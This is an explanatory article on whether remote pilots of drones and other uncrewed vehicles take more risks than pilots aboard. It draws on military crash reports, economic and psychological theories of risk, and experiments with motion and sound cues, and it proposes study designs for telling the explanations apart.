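# How operators handle risk aboard a vehicle and at a remote control station

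## What changes when the operator leaves the vehicle?

A remote pilot uses a radio link to fly or supervise an aircraft from a control station, sometimes on another continent. Armed forces use large uncrewed aircraft for surveillance and attack, and businesses use small electric ones for photography, surveys and inspections. People also operate some cars, ships and ground robots this way. "Uncrewed" here means that no operator is aboard, though the vehicle may still carry passengers.

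A pilot in a cockpit faces injury or death if the aircraft crashes. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, call this shared fate. Remote pilots don't face this danger, and many people in aviation suspect that this makes them more willing to take risks. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test, because so much else changes when the pilot moves to the ground.

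### The same weather from two seats

On 24 September 2015, a crew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had an MQ-1B Predator, a surveillance aircraft, circling over an undisclosed location. The forecast was for clear conditions, but when the pilot took over at 08:00 UTC, the tops of a solid cloud layer were 6,000 to 7,000 feet below the aircraft. At 08:21, the pilot and the sensor operator, who works the camera, looked around for weather. Later the crew talked about music and old postings. When a new sensor operator came on shift at 08:46, the outgoing one said that the clouds were building, but nobody suggested to the pilot that they look again.

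At 09:01:42 a Predator's sensor operator remarked that the clouds seemed to be getting closer. Four seconds later the pilot called for a weather scan. Eight seconds after that, as the camera turned to face forward, the aircraft flew into cloud and the satellite link faltered. Ice formed, the airspeed dropped from 80 knots to 60 within seven seconds, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The loss was about $5.2 million, and nobody was hurt. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Emmons, who led the inquiry behind the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, attributed the crash to the entry into cloud together with the break in the link. He named three contributing factors: unforecast weather, a breakdown of the crew's visual scan, and complacency.

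A pilot aboard a light aircraft in the same orbit would see the cloud grow through the window without having to turn a camera. They would feel the first bumps through the seat and see ice on the windscreen. The pilot would also know that a stall here could be fatal, and would probably turn away earlier than the crew in Nevada did.

Operators aboard a vehicle may handle risk differently from remote operators because they fear for their own safety, but being able to see out of a window could also explain the difference. Blaming complacency does not show which explanation is right, since cockpit crews get complacent too. The Predator pilot had also worked midnight shifts for six weeks and reported mental fatigue to investigators, although Emmons found no evidence that a lack of crew rest played a part.

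### Seven things that change together

Leaving the vehicle can change the operator's personal danger, sensory cues, and distance from the people who may be harmed. Control delay, the value of the vehicle, the level of automation, and the selection and training of operators can also change. Each of these could alter how somebody flies in bad weather.

The most obvious change is the loss of sensory information. Alan Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA-affiliated book chapter of 2016, writes that a remote pilot cannot hear hail, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and relies almost entirely on visual displays. The camera may give only a very narrow view. One pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about an aircraft with a stuck throttle, where nothing in the control station indicated the fault until the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past its assigned altitude. Kaliardos, Holbrook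 and Hobbs wrote in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) that it was still unclear how the loss of natural sensing affects pilots' tasks and safety.

Remote control also introduces delay. A command sent from a nearby antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, according to Hobbs. By satellite, the pilot may wait a second or more to see the response to a command. Even delays of less than 100 milliseconds can impair tasks that require continuous tracking. The link may also fail altogether. A turn towards high ground that was meant to be brief then becomes permanent if no second command gets through. A remote pilot who understood these risks would have reason to be more careful than a pilot in a cockpit, so the differences do not all affect behaviour in the same direction.

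Because of the delay, virtually all remotely piloted aircraft need some automation on board. The pilot's work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation and monitoring it instead of steering continuously. This shift alone can change how much risk people take. In a user study reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), participants landed drones with and without an automated assistant. As they came to trust the assistant, they flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some described themselves as "reckless". Their landing error grew from 0.08 metres in the earlier assisted landings to 0.11 metres in the later ones, and four of the five failed assisted landings came in the final four attempts. Without the assistant, they improved with practice. Five failures are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the participants'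 personal danger was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change in how they flew.

The vehicle may also be worth less. An aircraft without a cockpit can be much smaller, and some are attritable, which means cheap enough that the owner accepts losing some in use. A pilot who takes risks with an attritable aircraft may be doing what the owner wants. But some uncrewed aircraft are expensive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* put the value of an MQ-9 Reaper that crashed in September 2023 at $26.1 million.

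Distance from the people who may be harmed is harder to assess, because physical distance does not always create psychological distance. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms, draws on research with military drone operators to challenge the idea that removing the operator from the vehicle also removes the moral weight. Detailed sensor displays can make an operator feel closer to the people on the screen.

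The operators often differ too. Hobbs notes that some military remote pilots have no flying experience, though he thinks cockpit time probably gives people insights or attitudes that help them operate safely. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review from UNSW Canberra, reports few, if any, dedicated selection tests for civilian remote pilots. It also cautions against applying military findings to civilian work. Military teams mostly fly large fixed-wing aircraft, while civilians often work alone, flying a small rotorcraft within sight. Differences between remote and cockpit pilots can therefore come from who was recruited rather than from where they operate the aircraft.

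To attribute a difference in behaviour to the absence of danger, a researcher would have to hold the other six factors constant: displays, delay, the aircraft's value, the people at risk, automation and pilot training. Everyday comparisons don't come close to doing this, and even deliberate attempts to restore a sense of danger can change something else. Robert Joslin reports in *Remote control*, a 2021 article on shared fate and passenger aircraft, that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when the control station gives them motion cues. He describes the effect as a sensation of shared fate, and cites "numerous studies" without naming any. But motion cues put nobody in danger, and gentler flying could instead result from the information they give about what the aircraft is doing, or from a stronger sense of presence, the feeling of being in the remote place rather than in the control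 room.

Joslin also takes crew remarks from accident transcripts as signs of a detached attitude. In one, a crew member admits to being unsure what the aircraft is doing. The remark might reflect indifference or accurately describe what the displays were showing.

### Perception, tolerance and missing information

The statement that remote pilots take more risks runs together three claims, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

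Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how serious a harm is. Risk tolerance is how much perceived risk the person will accept for a given gain. *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots* (Hunter, 2002), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats these as separate sources of poor decisions. Pilots who perceive risk inaccurately may ignore or misread signs that call for immediate action, while those with high tolerance may choose a course that exposes them to hazards unnecessarily.

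Remote operation adds the possibility that the operator lacks the information to judge the risk at all. Even an operator with sound judgement and ordinary caution will fly into a storm that does not appear on the display.

Another weather loss from 2015 shows how difficult it is to tell whether a pilot tolerated a risk or failed to recognise it. On 17 October, a Predator pilot mistook a layer of cloud for haze and flew on towards it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lightning vs. Predator*, the aircraft met precipitation about 45 minutes later, and the video recorded a lightning strike three minutes after that. Stephen Losey reported in *Air Force Times* that the pilot missed other signs of changing weather, but that investigators had no evidence the pilot intentionally flew too close to a thunderstorm. This suggests that the pilot misperceived the weather or had poor information,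 rather than tolerated the risk.

An MQ-9A Reaper crashed in Afghanistan in May after its crew tried to steer around developing storms and entered a cloud that concealed lightning. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash notes that the aircraft had no weather radar and that storm clouds in the Afghan mountains commonly grow to 40,000 feet in less than 15 minutes. Missing information may well explain why the crew flew into the cloud.

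The September crash fits none of the three neatly. The crew could have learned about the cloud ahead by turning a camera, which took eight seconds. How often people look depends partly on how much they think they have to lose, so low stakes can cause a lack of information.

### How far should the limit move?

Even a perfectly conscientious remote pilot should accept a higher chance of losing the aircraft than a pilot aboard should. A calculation shows why, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

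Suppose that continuing a mission through doubtful weather is worth 1 unit. A crash would mean a loss of 50 units for the vehicle, 900 for the death of a pilot aboard, and an average of 50 for harm to third parties, who are people outside the operation, such as those on the ground or in other aircraft. The pilot should continue while the chance of a crash multiplied by the total loss is below 1, so the chance must stay below 1 divided by the total loss.

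| Pilot | Cost of a crash, as the pilot counts it | Continue while the chance of a crash is below | Expected third-party harm at that limit, at full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard | 50 + 50 + 900 = 1,000 | 1/1000 (0.1%) | 0.05 |
| Remote | 50 + 50 = 100 | 1/100 (1%) | 0.5 |
| Remote, counting third-party harm at half its value | 50 + 25 = 75 | 1/75 (1.33%) | 0.67 |

The limit on acceptable crash risk rises from 0.1% to 1% because the stakes are lower. The remote pilot cares as much as before about the aircraft and other people but no longer risks dying in a crash. Only the further rise from 1% to 1.33% is a distortion, because the pilot gives less weight to a harm that has not shrunk. A remote pilot who accepts a 0.8% chance of a crash is not necessarily reckless, even though that is eight times the limit for a pilot aboard.

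Errors of perception affect the pilot's estimate of the risk, not how much risk the pilot will accept. Suppose the highest chance of a crash that a remote pilot will accept is still 1%. If the true chance is 2% but the pilot puts it at 0.5%, the pilot flies on, though nothing is wrong with the pilot's values. The pilot may have misjudged a danger that the screen showed, which is an error of perception, or the screen may not have shown it, in which case the information was missing. To an observer, either case looks the same as a high tolerance for risk.

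The wording of a risk test matters because onboard and remote pilots may interpret it differently. *Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients* (Knecht and Frazier, 2015) measured pilots' risk tolerance by setting the chance of "significant damage to your aircraft" against a gain that included fuel cost. To a pilot in the cockpit, damage to the aircraft implies a risk of injury or death. A remote pilot could treat the same question as one about property, in which case the two sets of answers would not be comparable.

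The last column of the table shows that the expected harm to third parties at the limit grows tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, even with no distortion. The pilot aboard turned back early mainly for fear of dying, which also protected the people below. Removing the pilot from the aircraft removes that protection, even if the pilot's concern for others stays the same. Passengers would also lose it if a remote pilot took charge of their aircraft, which is the prospect that concerns Joslin. Fixed rules can replace some of this protection because they do not depend on what the pilot has at stake. For example, the Air Force requires Predator and Reaper pilots to stay 25 nautical miles from known thunderstorms.

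When an engine fails, a pilot in the cockpit tries to save the aircraft and the people in it, a habit that Hobbs calls the "manned mindset". A remote pilot can sacrifice the aircraft to protect people on the ground, who now bear the risk along with the occupants of other aircraft. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, a 2015 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues accepted that risk management may differ with nobody aboard, but held the pilot responsible for life and property on the ground and in other aircraft. Remote operators may still want to save the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force found that when a Reaper's engine failed in 2025, a liaison officer directed the crew to attempt a soft forced landing to preserve the aircraft, and the crew picked a relatively isolated patch of land.

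### An open question in 2016

The arithmetic shows what a remote pilot ought to do under certain assumptions, but finding out what remote pilots actually do requires evidence. Hobbs's chapter ends with questions that human-factors researchers had yet to answer, including whether the lack of shared fate affects decisions.

Later writers have leaned towards the view that remote operators take more risks because they do not share the vehicle's fate, though with varying confidence. Joslin writes that studies have largely found this effect. The UNSW Canberra review repeats an earlier paper's suggestion that a remote pilot may manoeuvre more aggressively for this reason, without stating it more firmly. In 2024, Kaliardos and colleagues listed eight areas for human-factors research, including natural sensing, link performance and automation. They left out shared fate, but did not claim that their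 list was complete.

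## Why might personal danger affect how people handle risk?

If safety makes remote pilots bolder, it could do so in several ways. A pilot on the ground might trade the extra safety for a better chance of finishing the mission, care less about a loss that falls on the aircraft's owner, or simply feel less afraid. Economists and psychologists have theories about each. Most of their evidence comes from car drivers, students and people choosing between gambles, so it only suggests how remote pilots might behave.

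### Using up a safety gain

Risk compensation means responding to a safety improvement by taking less care, which offsets some or all of the gain. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces the idea in road safety to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, who set it out in 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman developed it more fully in a 1975 study of safety features that the US government required in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them: seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels.

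Peltzman was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He argued that extra deaths outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. He was less confident about how drivers had behaved. According to the abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

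Suppose the new features halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash but don't protect pedestrians. If drivers then crash one and a half times as often, their own deaths still fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. If drivers crash twice as often, their own deaths don't fall and pedestrian deaths double. Similarly, moving a pilot from the cockpit to a remote control station protects the pilot in a crash but not people on the ground.

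The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis. He proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. If so, a safety device brings no lasting fall in accidents unless it also changes the target. The theory is hard to apply to remote pilots. A pilot at a desk in Nevada cannot return to the old level of personal danger, however badly they fly the aircraft, so the theory sets no limit on their recklessness. In Peltzman's version, pilots would take more risk only until the remaining drawbacks outweighed the gain. The rise from 0.1% to 1% in the earlier calculation is an example.

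The main objections to Peltzman came from Leon Robertson. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and safer designs. Peltzman had related national trends in deaths to economic and other variables, but those trends do not show which cars were hitting pedestrians. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for vehicle type and age. The federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas full compensation by drivers would have produced more pedestrian deaths. The abstract gives the overall difference as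 about 37,000 deaths.

After Robertson published his results, many researchers still believed the standards had failed to save lives, as Graham and Garber (1984) noted in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*. But his results are strong evidence against the claim that drivers offset all of a safety gain by taking more risks, though they don't rule out a small offset.

A driver wearing a seat belt can still die, so neither man's data show what happens when there is no personal danger. Personal danger may not be necessary for compensation, since the participants who landed drones faster as they came to trust an automated assistant were never in any danger. They seem to have compensated for a lower chance of crashing, and that lower chance would also affect a pilot in a cockpit.

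### When somebody else pays

People sometimes take more risk, or less care, because somebody else will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, and Kenneth Arrow brought it into modern economics with his 1963 article on medical care. Unlike in risk compensation, where people respond to a loss that has become smaller, the loss in moral hazard may be as large as ever but falls on others.

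Most professional pilots don't own the aircraft they fly, so moral hazard over its value already exists in the cockpit. Moving them to a control station removes the personal stake that kept it in check. The figures from the earlier calculation show how large this effect could be. Suppose a pilot cares about only a tenth of the 100 units that the owner and third parties would lose in a crash. Aboard, the pilot adds those 10 units to 900 units of personal loss and turns back when the chance of a crash reaches 0.11%, barely above the justified limit of 0.1%. At a control station, the same pilot considers only the 10 units and keeps going until the chance reaches 10%, ten times the justified limit of 1%.

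The theory therefore predicts that remote pilots will take excessive risks when they gain from finishing the mission and lose little from a crash. An employer can change that by making pilots expect to lose their job or licence if they crash.

The closest evidence for the moral hazard theory comes from an experiment on risking other people's money, but it supports a rival explanation at least as well. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström, 2013) reports an experiment that recruited participants at random from the Danish population and used real payments. On average, people took the same risks for others as for themselves when nobody could lose, but took more for others when losses were possible. The paper attributes the difference to weaker loss aversion (the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size). That explanation concerns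 how people feel about a loss, whereas a person under moral hazard calculates that somebody else will pay.

### Fear and distance

"Risk as Feelings" (George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch, 2001) argues that danger causes an emotional reaction, which can influence a choice separately from any calculation of the odds. A pilot who knows from the forecast that ice is unlikely may still turn back because the first bump is frightening. A remote pilot with the same forecast would feel less fear and base the decision more on the odds.

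If operators feel less fear at a remote control station than aboard a vehicle, most would take more risk there, since psychologists commonly find that fear and anxiety discourage risk-taking. Frightened people also tend to judge harm as more likely, so fear could affect both how much risk operators perceive and how much they tolerate.

Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, tested a related prediction, that people are less cautious when a stranger will bear the result. Participants used weather forecasts to make decisions either for themselves or for another participant. In one experiment they chose crops to make the most of a virtual budget, and in another they decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze to limit losses. Those who decided for strangers were less cautious in the road-salting experiment, as predicted, but the crop experiment did not support the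 prediction.

A more direct check is to measure people's feelings when they decide. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option in a work scenario, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and then rated how emotionally aroused they had felt. The local government leaders reported less arousal when deciding for a colleague (3.82 on a nine-point scale) than for themselves (4.59), but took almost exactly the same risks. The other three experiments found no significant difference in arousal. The scenarios involved matters such as layoffs and pensions and posed no physical danger, so the results are only weak evidence about bodily fear.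 They do weaken the assumption that a small drop in emotion leads to bolder choices.

Distance may also lead people to think about events more abstractly, according to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman reviewed in 2010. The distance can be in time or space, or it can be social, as with a stranger, or hypothetical, as with an unlikely event. A remote pilot might therefore think about completing a surveillance mission while a pilot aboard thinks about the ice on the wing.

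Abstract thinking does not necessarily make people reckless. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people chose between certain and uncertain rewards for themselves and for others. The two sets of choices differed more as psychological distance grew. Most participants were too cautious when choosing for themselves and took more risk for others. About 10% took more risk than the odds justified when choosing for themselves and took less risk for others, although this group was too small for a reliable comparison. When choosing for others, both groups moved towards the option with the better average return.

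Ziegler and Tunney (2015), in *Who’s been framed?*, found a similar pattern when they described the same gamble as a gain or as a loss. Participants gambled more often for others than for themselves when it was described as a gain (39.9% versus 36.5%), and less often when it was described as a loss (57.9% versus 60.9%). If physical distance has the same effect, it would lead a timid pilot to take more risks and a reckless pilot to take fewer. But in both studies the researchers varied whose money was at stake, not how far participants were from a hazard.

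### Choosing for other people

A remote pilot who carries passengers or flies over a town risks other people's lives. Many experiments compare the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others, and several meta-analyses combine the results of such studies to estimate the overall difference.

Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people take slightly more risk when choosing for others than for themselves. Mayiwar reports their pooled effect as d = 0.10, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the two averages. With an effect that size, a randomly picked person choosing for someone else would take more risk than a randomly picked person choosing for themselves about 53% of the time.

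Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, found no overall difference between people's choices for themselves and for others in 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Their estimate was 0.009 on nearly the same scale (95% confidence interval −0.092 to 0.109). That interval includes Polman and Wu's figure, so the two reviews are compatible, and any average effect is very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, covering 18 studies with 4,784 participants, found the opposite tendency. People were more cautious for others by 0.15 standard deviations, and by 0.33 where losses were possible, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021).

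The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of decision. Batteux and colleagues found that people took considerably more risk for others in decisions about relationships (0.571, from 8 studies) and less in medical decisions (−0.297, from 11). They also took less risk for others when the choice involved a loss, contrary to the Danish experiment. A crash is a loss that can injure people, so the medical results are probably a better guide to flying than the relationship results. The financial studies are a poor guide because nearly all used small sums.

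In the study closest to this subject, *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) gave 270 students scenarios involving everyday physical danger, such as whether to take a pill to stay awake and study. Students chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves. They expected the friend to take about the same risks as they would, so they were not just guessing what the friend wanted. Stone and colleagues suggest that people deciding for others tend to do what their society approves of, which in matters of physical safety is caution. Consistent with this account, 309 students in an earlier test picked the risky option in 43.2% of the safety scenarios when describing how they would really behave, and in 29.8% when describing their ideal selves.

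On this account, a remote pilot with passengers might take more care of their lives than of the pilot's own. Professionals may be less affected by who bears the outcome. The financial advisers in Mayiwar's first experiment rated their preference for the risky option at 3.45 out of 9 for themselves and 3.19 for a client, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other three experiments, the averages differed by 0.05 or less. The smallest difference each experiment could reliably detect was roughly 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations, so they could have missed an effect as small as Polman and Wu's.

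Many remote flights carry nobody and endanger few people, so the pilot often has no one else to protect. The experiments provide little evidence about how willing a pilot would be to lose an empty aircraft.

### Could a safe pilot judge better?

Fear may also make people worse at handling danger. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses. A frightened pilot might fixate on one warning light and miss the falling airspeed, or handle the controls roughly. A remote pilot in the same emergency could think more clearly and make fewer mistakes, while being just as willing to take a risk.

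Evidence from pilots is suggestive at best. Luciani, Veneziani and colleagues (2022), in *Safety at high altitude*, surveyed 80 pilots about how well they managed their emotions and how they regarded risk. Pilots who had more trouble with their emotions scored higher on risk orientation, which included a question about descending below the minimum height to get home. The correlation was 0.26, so differences in emotional control accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. These pilots were also less confident (a correlation of −0.46). But the risk scale was not very reliable, and the survey measured lasting difficulty with emotions rather than fear in an emergency. It also cannot show whether the emotional difficulties came before the attitudes to risk.

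Mayiwar's data on professionals provide another weak test of Easterbrook's idea. Financial advisers who felt more aroused reported slightly less careful analysis, with a correlation of −0.13, but none of the other three experiments found a significant link. A proper test would give pilots the same emergency under high and low stress and count their errors. Even a simulator would not settle the question, because a simulator pilot, like a remote pilot, knows that a crash will not hurt them.

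There is better evidence that fear for one's life does not guarantee caution. In *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Normal Operations*, Harris, Fein and Machin (2022) reviewed ten studies that included commercial pilots. The most common form of risk-taking was continuing to fly by sight into weather that required instruments, although pilots know how dangerous this is. Harris and colleagues found that pilots faced pressure to continue flights and gradually came to accept risks that had not yet caused harm.

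Some of the pressure to continue a flight comes from being aboard. Pilots may want to impress their passengers, and they need the aircraft to get them home. A remote pilot has no passengers alongside and doesn't need the aircraft to get home. Operating remotely therefore removes some reasons to continue, as well as one reason to turn back, the pilot's own safety.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

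The theories disagree most clearly about the effects of three changes that a researcher could make separately. The first is to remove the danger but keep the information, using a control station that reproduces everything a pilot could see, hear and feel. The second is to keep the danger but remove information, by covering the cockpit windows and giving the pilot only a narrow camera view. The third is to leave both unchanged but make the operator answerable for losses, through a share of the cost or some other penalty. The table gives each theory's predictions.

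| Explanation | Danger removed, information kept | Information removed, danger kept | Operator answerable for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | More risk, until the remaining costs outweigh the gain | More care, if the operator realises that the view is poor | More care, because a crash has a personal cost again |
| Moral hazard | More risk, if others bear what is left of the loss | Little change, because the operator still stands to be hurt | More care, in proportion to the operator's share of the loss |
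| Risk as feelings | Less fear, and choices closer to the calculated odds | Less fear, if the missing cues were the frightening ones | More care only if the penalty itself causes worry |
| Psychological distance | Little change, if vivid information keeps the event close | More abstract thinking, even aboard | Choices closer to those the operator would make if personally at risk |
| Choosing for others | More care where others could be hurt and caution is the norm | Little change, because the same people bear the harm | A smaller gap between choices for oneself and for others |
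| Fear harms performance | Fewer errors, with no set change in willingness to take risks | More errors, if uncertainty adds to the fear | More errors, if the threat of a penalty adds stress |

The covered cockpit would be especially informative. If risk compensation is right, a pilot who knew the view was poor would slow down or turn back, but if pilots depend on frightening cues to stay careful, the same pilot would fly on calmly in real danger. Under any of these theories, missing information would cause some bad decisions, and those mistakes would look like a remote pilot's even though the pilot's life was at stake.

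Risk compensation and moral hazard both predict that a pilot who is not in personal danger will choose to enter worse weather. Easterbrook's idea predicts that the pilot will cope better with whatever weather the aircraft meets. Both effects could occur in the same person, so counting crashes would not be enough to tell them apart. A researcher would have to record the decision to enter the weather separately from the flying that followed.

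The evidence on accountability is sparse and inconsistent. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which the difference between choices for oneself and for others disappeared once decision-makers were accountable, but they found too few such studies to combine. Demnitz required half of the participants to justify their decisions. In the road-salting experiment, this made people who were deciding for strangers less cautious, whereas an employer would hope for more caution. However, having to explain a decision is milder than being penalised for it, and none of the participants risked losing a licence.

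## What do experiments show about remote pilots and risk?

Few, if any, experiments on remote pilots have varied only the pilot's personal danger. Most have varied something else, such as what the pilot can hear or feel, how much the automation does, or who the pilot is. They provide evidence about missing information and judgement, but very little about whether pilots take more risks when they are not in danger themselves.

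### An experiment that changes only the danger

A hypothetical experiment uses a light aircraft that pilots can fly either from a seat inside it or from a control station on the ground. Each pilot does both. Covers over the cabin windows force the pilot aboard to use the same camera picture and instruments as on the ground. The researcher adds the radio link's delay to the cabin controls, and gives the control station a moving seat and engine noise. The penalty for damaging the aircraft is the same in both places. On every flight the weather ahead gets worse, and the researcher records when the pilot turns back.

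At set points during the flight, the pilot also estimates the chance of a crash. If the estimates are lower on the ground than aboard, being safe has changed how the pilot perceives the risk. If the estimates are the same but the pilot accepts a higher chance of a crash when on the ground, being safe has changed the pilot's tolerance for risk. Both seats provide the same information, so missing information can't explain either result.

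Researchers already have a suitable task for studying risk, in which pilots must decide whether to continue into bad weather or divert. Wiegmann and Goh (2000) used it on a simulated cross-country flight in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*. They compared pilots who continued with those who diverted on how they had assessed the situation, how they perceived the risk and what motivated them. Because all the pilots were in a simulator, the study could not show how real danger affects the decision.

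To compare pilots aboard with remote pilots, an experiment has to put those aboard in real danger, and they have to believe in it. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers send volunteers into icing conditions to see when they become too afraid to continue. A second pilot with a clear view could take over if something went wrong, but the volunteer would know that, which would reduce the difference in danger between flying aboard and flying remotely. It would be easier to start with a car on a closed track, since people can drive it at low speed from inside or remotely.

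The other obstacle is the number of pilots needed. Suppose that 30% of pilots aboard would continue into doubtful weather, compared with 40% of pilots on the ground. A researcher would need about 360 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 60% of the pilots on the ground continued, about 42 in each group would be enough. Testing the same pilots both aboard and on the ground would reduce the numbers, but pilots who had already met the bad weather once would expect it the second time.

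No published experiment of this kind has been found, though one may exist. Researchers have more often compared types of operator. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, a master's thesis from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, examined how professional background and two levels of automation affected operators' performance on uncrewed missions. The results may help an employer choose operators, but the study didn't vary their personal danger.

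### Do motion cues make remote pilots gentler?

Joslin states that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when they have motion cues. This sounds like the missing result, but it may come from a question that had not yet been answered. A likely source is a paper by James Hing and Paul Oh of Drexel University, in a collection that *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Valavanis, Oh and Piegl, 2008) introduces. Joslin writes about how motion cues could affect a remote pilot's "decision-making process and risk-taking behaviour", and Hing and Oh use almost the same words in a question they hoped to answer later.

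Hing and Oh built a system that passes an aircraft's movements to a cockpit on a motion platform. Their hypothesis that a lack of shared fate makes operators too aggressive came from discussions with cognitive psychologists. They planned to test Predator pilots with and without experience flying crewed aircraft, as well as pilots who fly by watching the aircraft directly, but left this work to the second part of a three-part project.

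The first part tested only the equipment. In one trial, somebody turned a motion sensor by hand, and the platform followed with a noticeable lag. In another, the stick in the cockpit moved the control surfaces of a model aircraft. A pilot on the ground also flew the model by ordinary radio control, and the team replayed the recorded flight on the platform. The sensor's readings wrongly showed the nose rising for most of the flight, so the platform moved to the limit of its travel and stayed there. The paper does not report how anybody flew with motion cues and has no results on aggressiveness or risk.

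A later study from the same group did test people, but it changed the view rather than the motion. In *An indoor study to evaluate a mixed-reality interface for unmanned aerial vehicle operations*, Hing, Menda and colleagues tested a "chase view", which shows the aircraft from behind. It improved performance and awareness of the situation, and measurements of brain activity indicated a lower workload. These benefits came from better information, and they don't show whether the pilots took fewer risks.

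Another experiment comes closer to supporting Joslin. In *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues noted that Hing and Oh had postponed any evaluation with people, and ran their own. Participants sat in a cabin on the end of a large robot arm and flew a small four-rotor drone in an indoor hall. They had to move it to a point about 3.5 metres away and hold it for three seconds inside an imaginary box 3 centimetres across.

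The participants were 16 novices aged 22 to 32. Four could not do the task, which left 12. The cabin tilted with the quadcopter in some trials, stayed still in others, and in the rest gave the participant a sensation of accelerating towards the target. Everyone did 27 trials with the real quadcopter and 27 with a simulated one.

Participants used smaller stick movements when the cabin tilted with the aircraft than when the cabin stayed still. The average deflection was 13% smaller with the real quadcopter (0.131 against 0.151) and 22% smaller with the simulated one (0.085 against 0.110). Average completion times were almost the same in both conditions with the real quadcopter, but with the simulated one the tilting cabin raised the average from 45 seconds to 60.

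Robuffo Giordano and colleagues call this effect shared fate and suggest that people who felt the motion took more care, as if they were aboard. But the task did not involve a decision about risk. An automatic system held the quadcopter's height and overrode any command that would have taken it too close to a wall. The researchers also offered no reward that would have made a risk worth taking.

As with Joslin's claim, the extra information could explain the gentler control. Participants may also have moved the stick less to avoid unpleasant tilting, because the researchers multiplied the angle by three, so that a 6-degree tilt of the quadcopter became 18 degrees in the cabin. The sensation of accelerating towards the target, which gave participants no information about how the aircraft was moving, made no significant difference to how they used the stick.

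Motion cues led a dozen novices to steer more gently while positioning a drone. This result is too narrow to support a general claim about risk-taking by remote pilots, and it does not show that the novices steered gently because they sensed danger.

### Sound and missing information

In the US Federal Aviation Administration study *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) used a simulated control station for an uncrewed aircraft to test how pilots respond to system failures. The study examined the effects of the sensory information available, the level of automation and the participants' experience of flying crewed aircraft. Sound improved responses to engine failures but not to heading failures, which affect the direction of flight.

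This pattern suggests that sound helped because of the information it carried. A failing engine changes pitch or goes quiet, whereas an aircraft drifting off course may sound the same. If engine noise had helped by making pilots feel aboard and in danger, they should have become more alert to both kinds of failure. The result is only indirect evidence against that explanation, because a pilot could feel more alert and still hear no sign of the drift.

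In *Sensational Development*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, Darby (2012) drew the practical lesson that more sensory information may not improve performance. A cue's usefulness depends on whether it reveals the particular fault. Reaction speed is weak evidence of risk tolerance, since a pilot who has not noticed a failure has not chosen to accept it.

UNSW's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019) describes a similar study, which examined how audiovisual feedback affected the performance of 18 pilots. Pilots who use an onboard camera to fly an aircraft they can't see usually have no live sound. The study therefore concerns a cue that many real control stations lack, but like the earlier research, it is about the information pilots receive.

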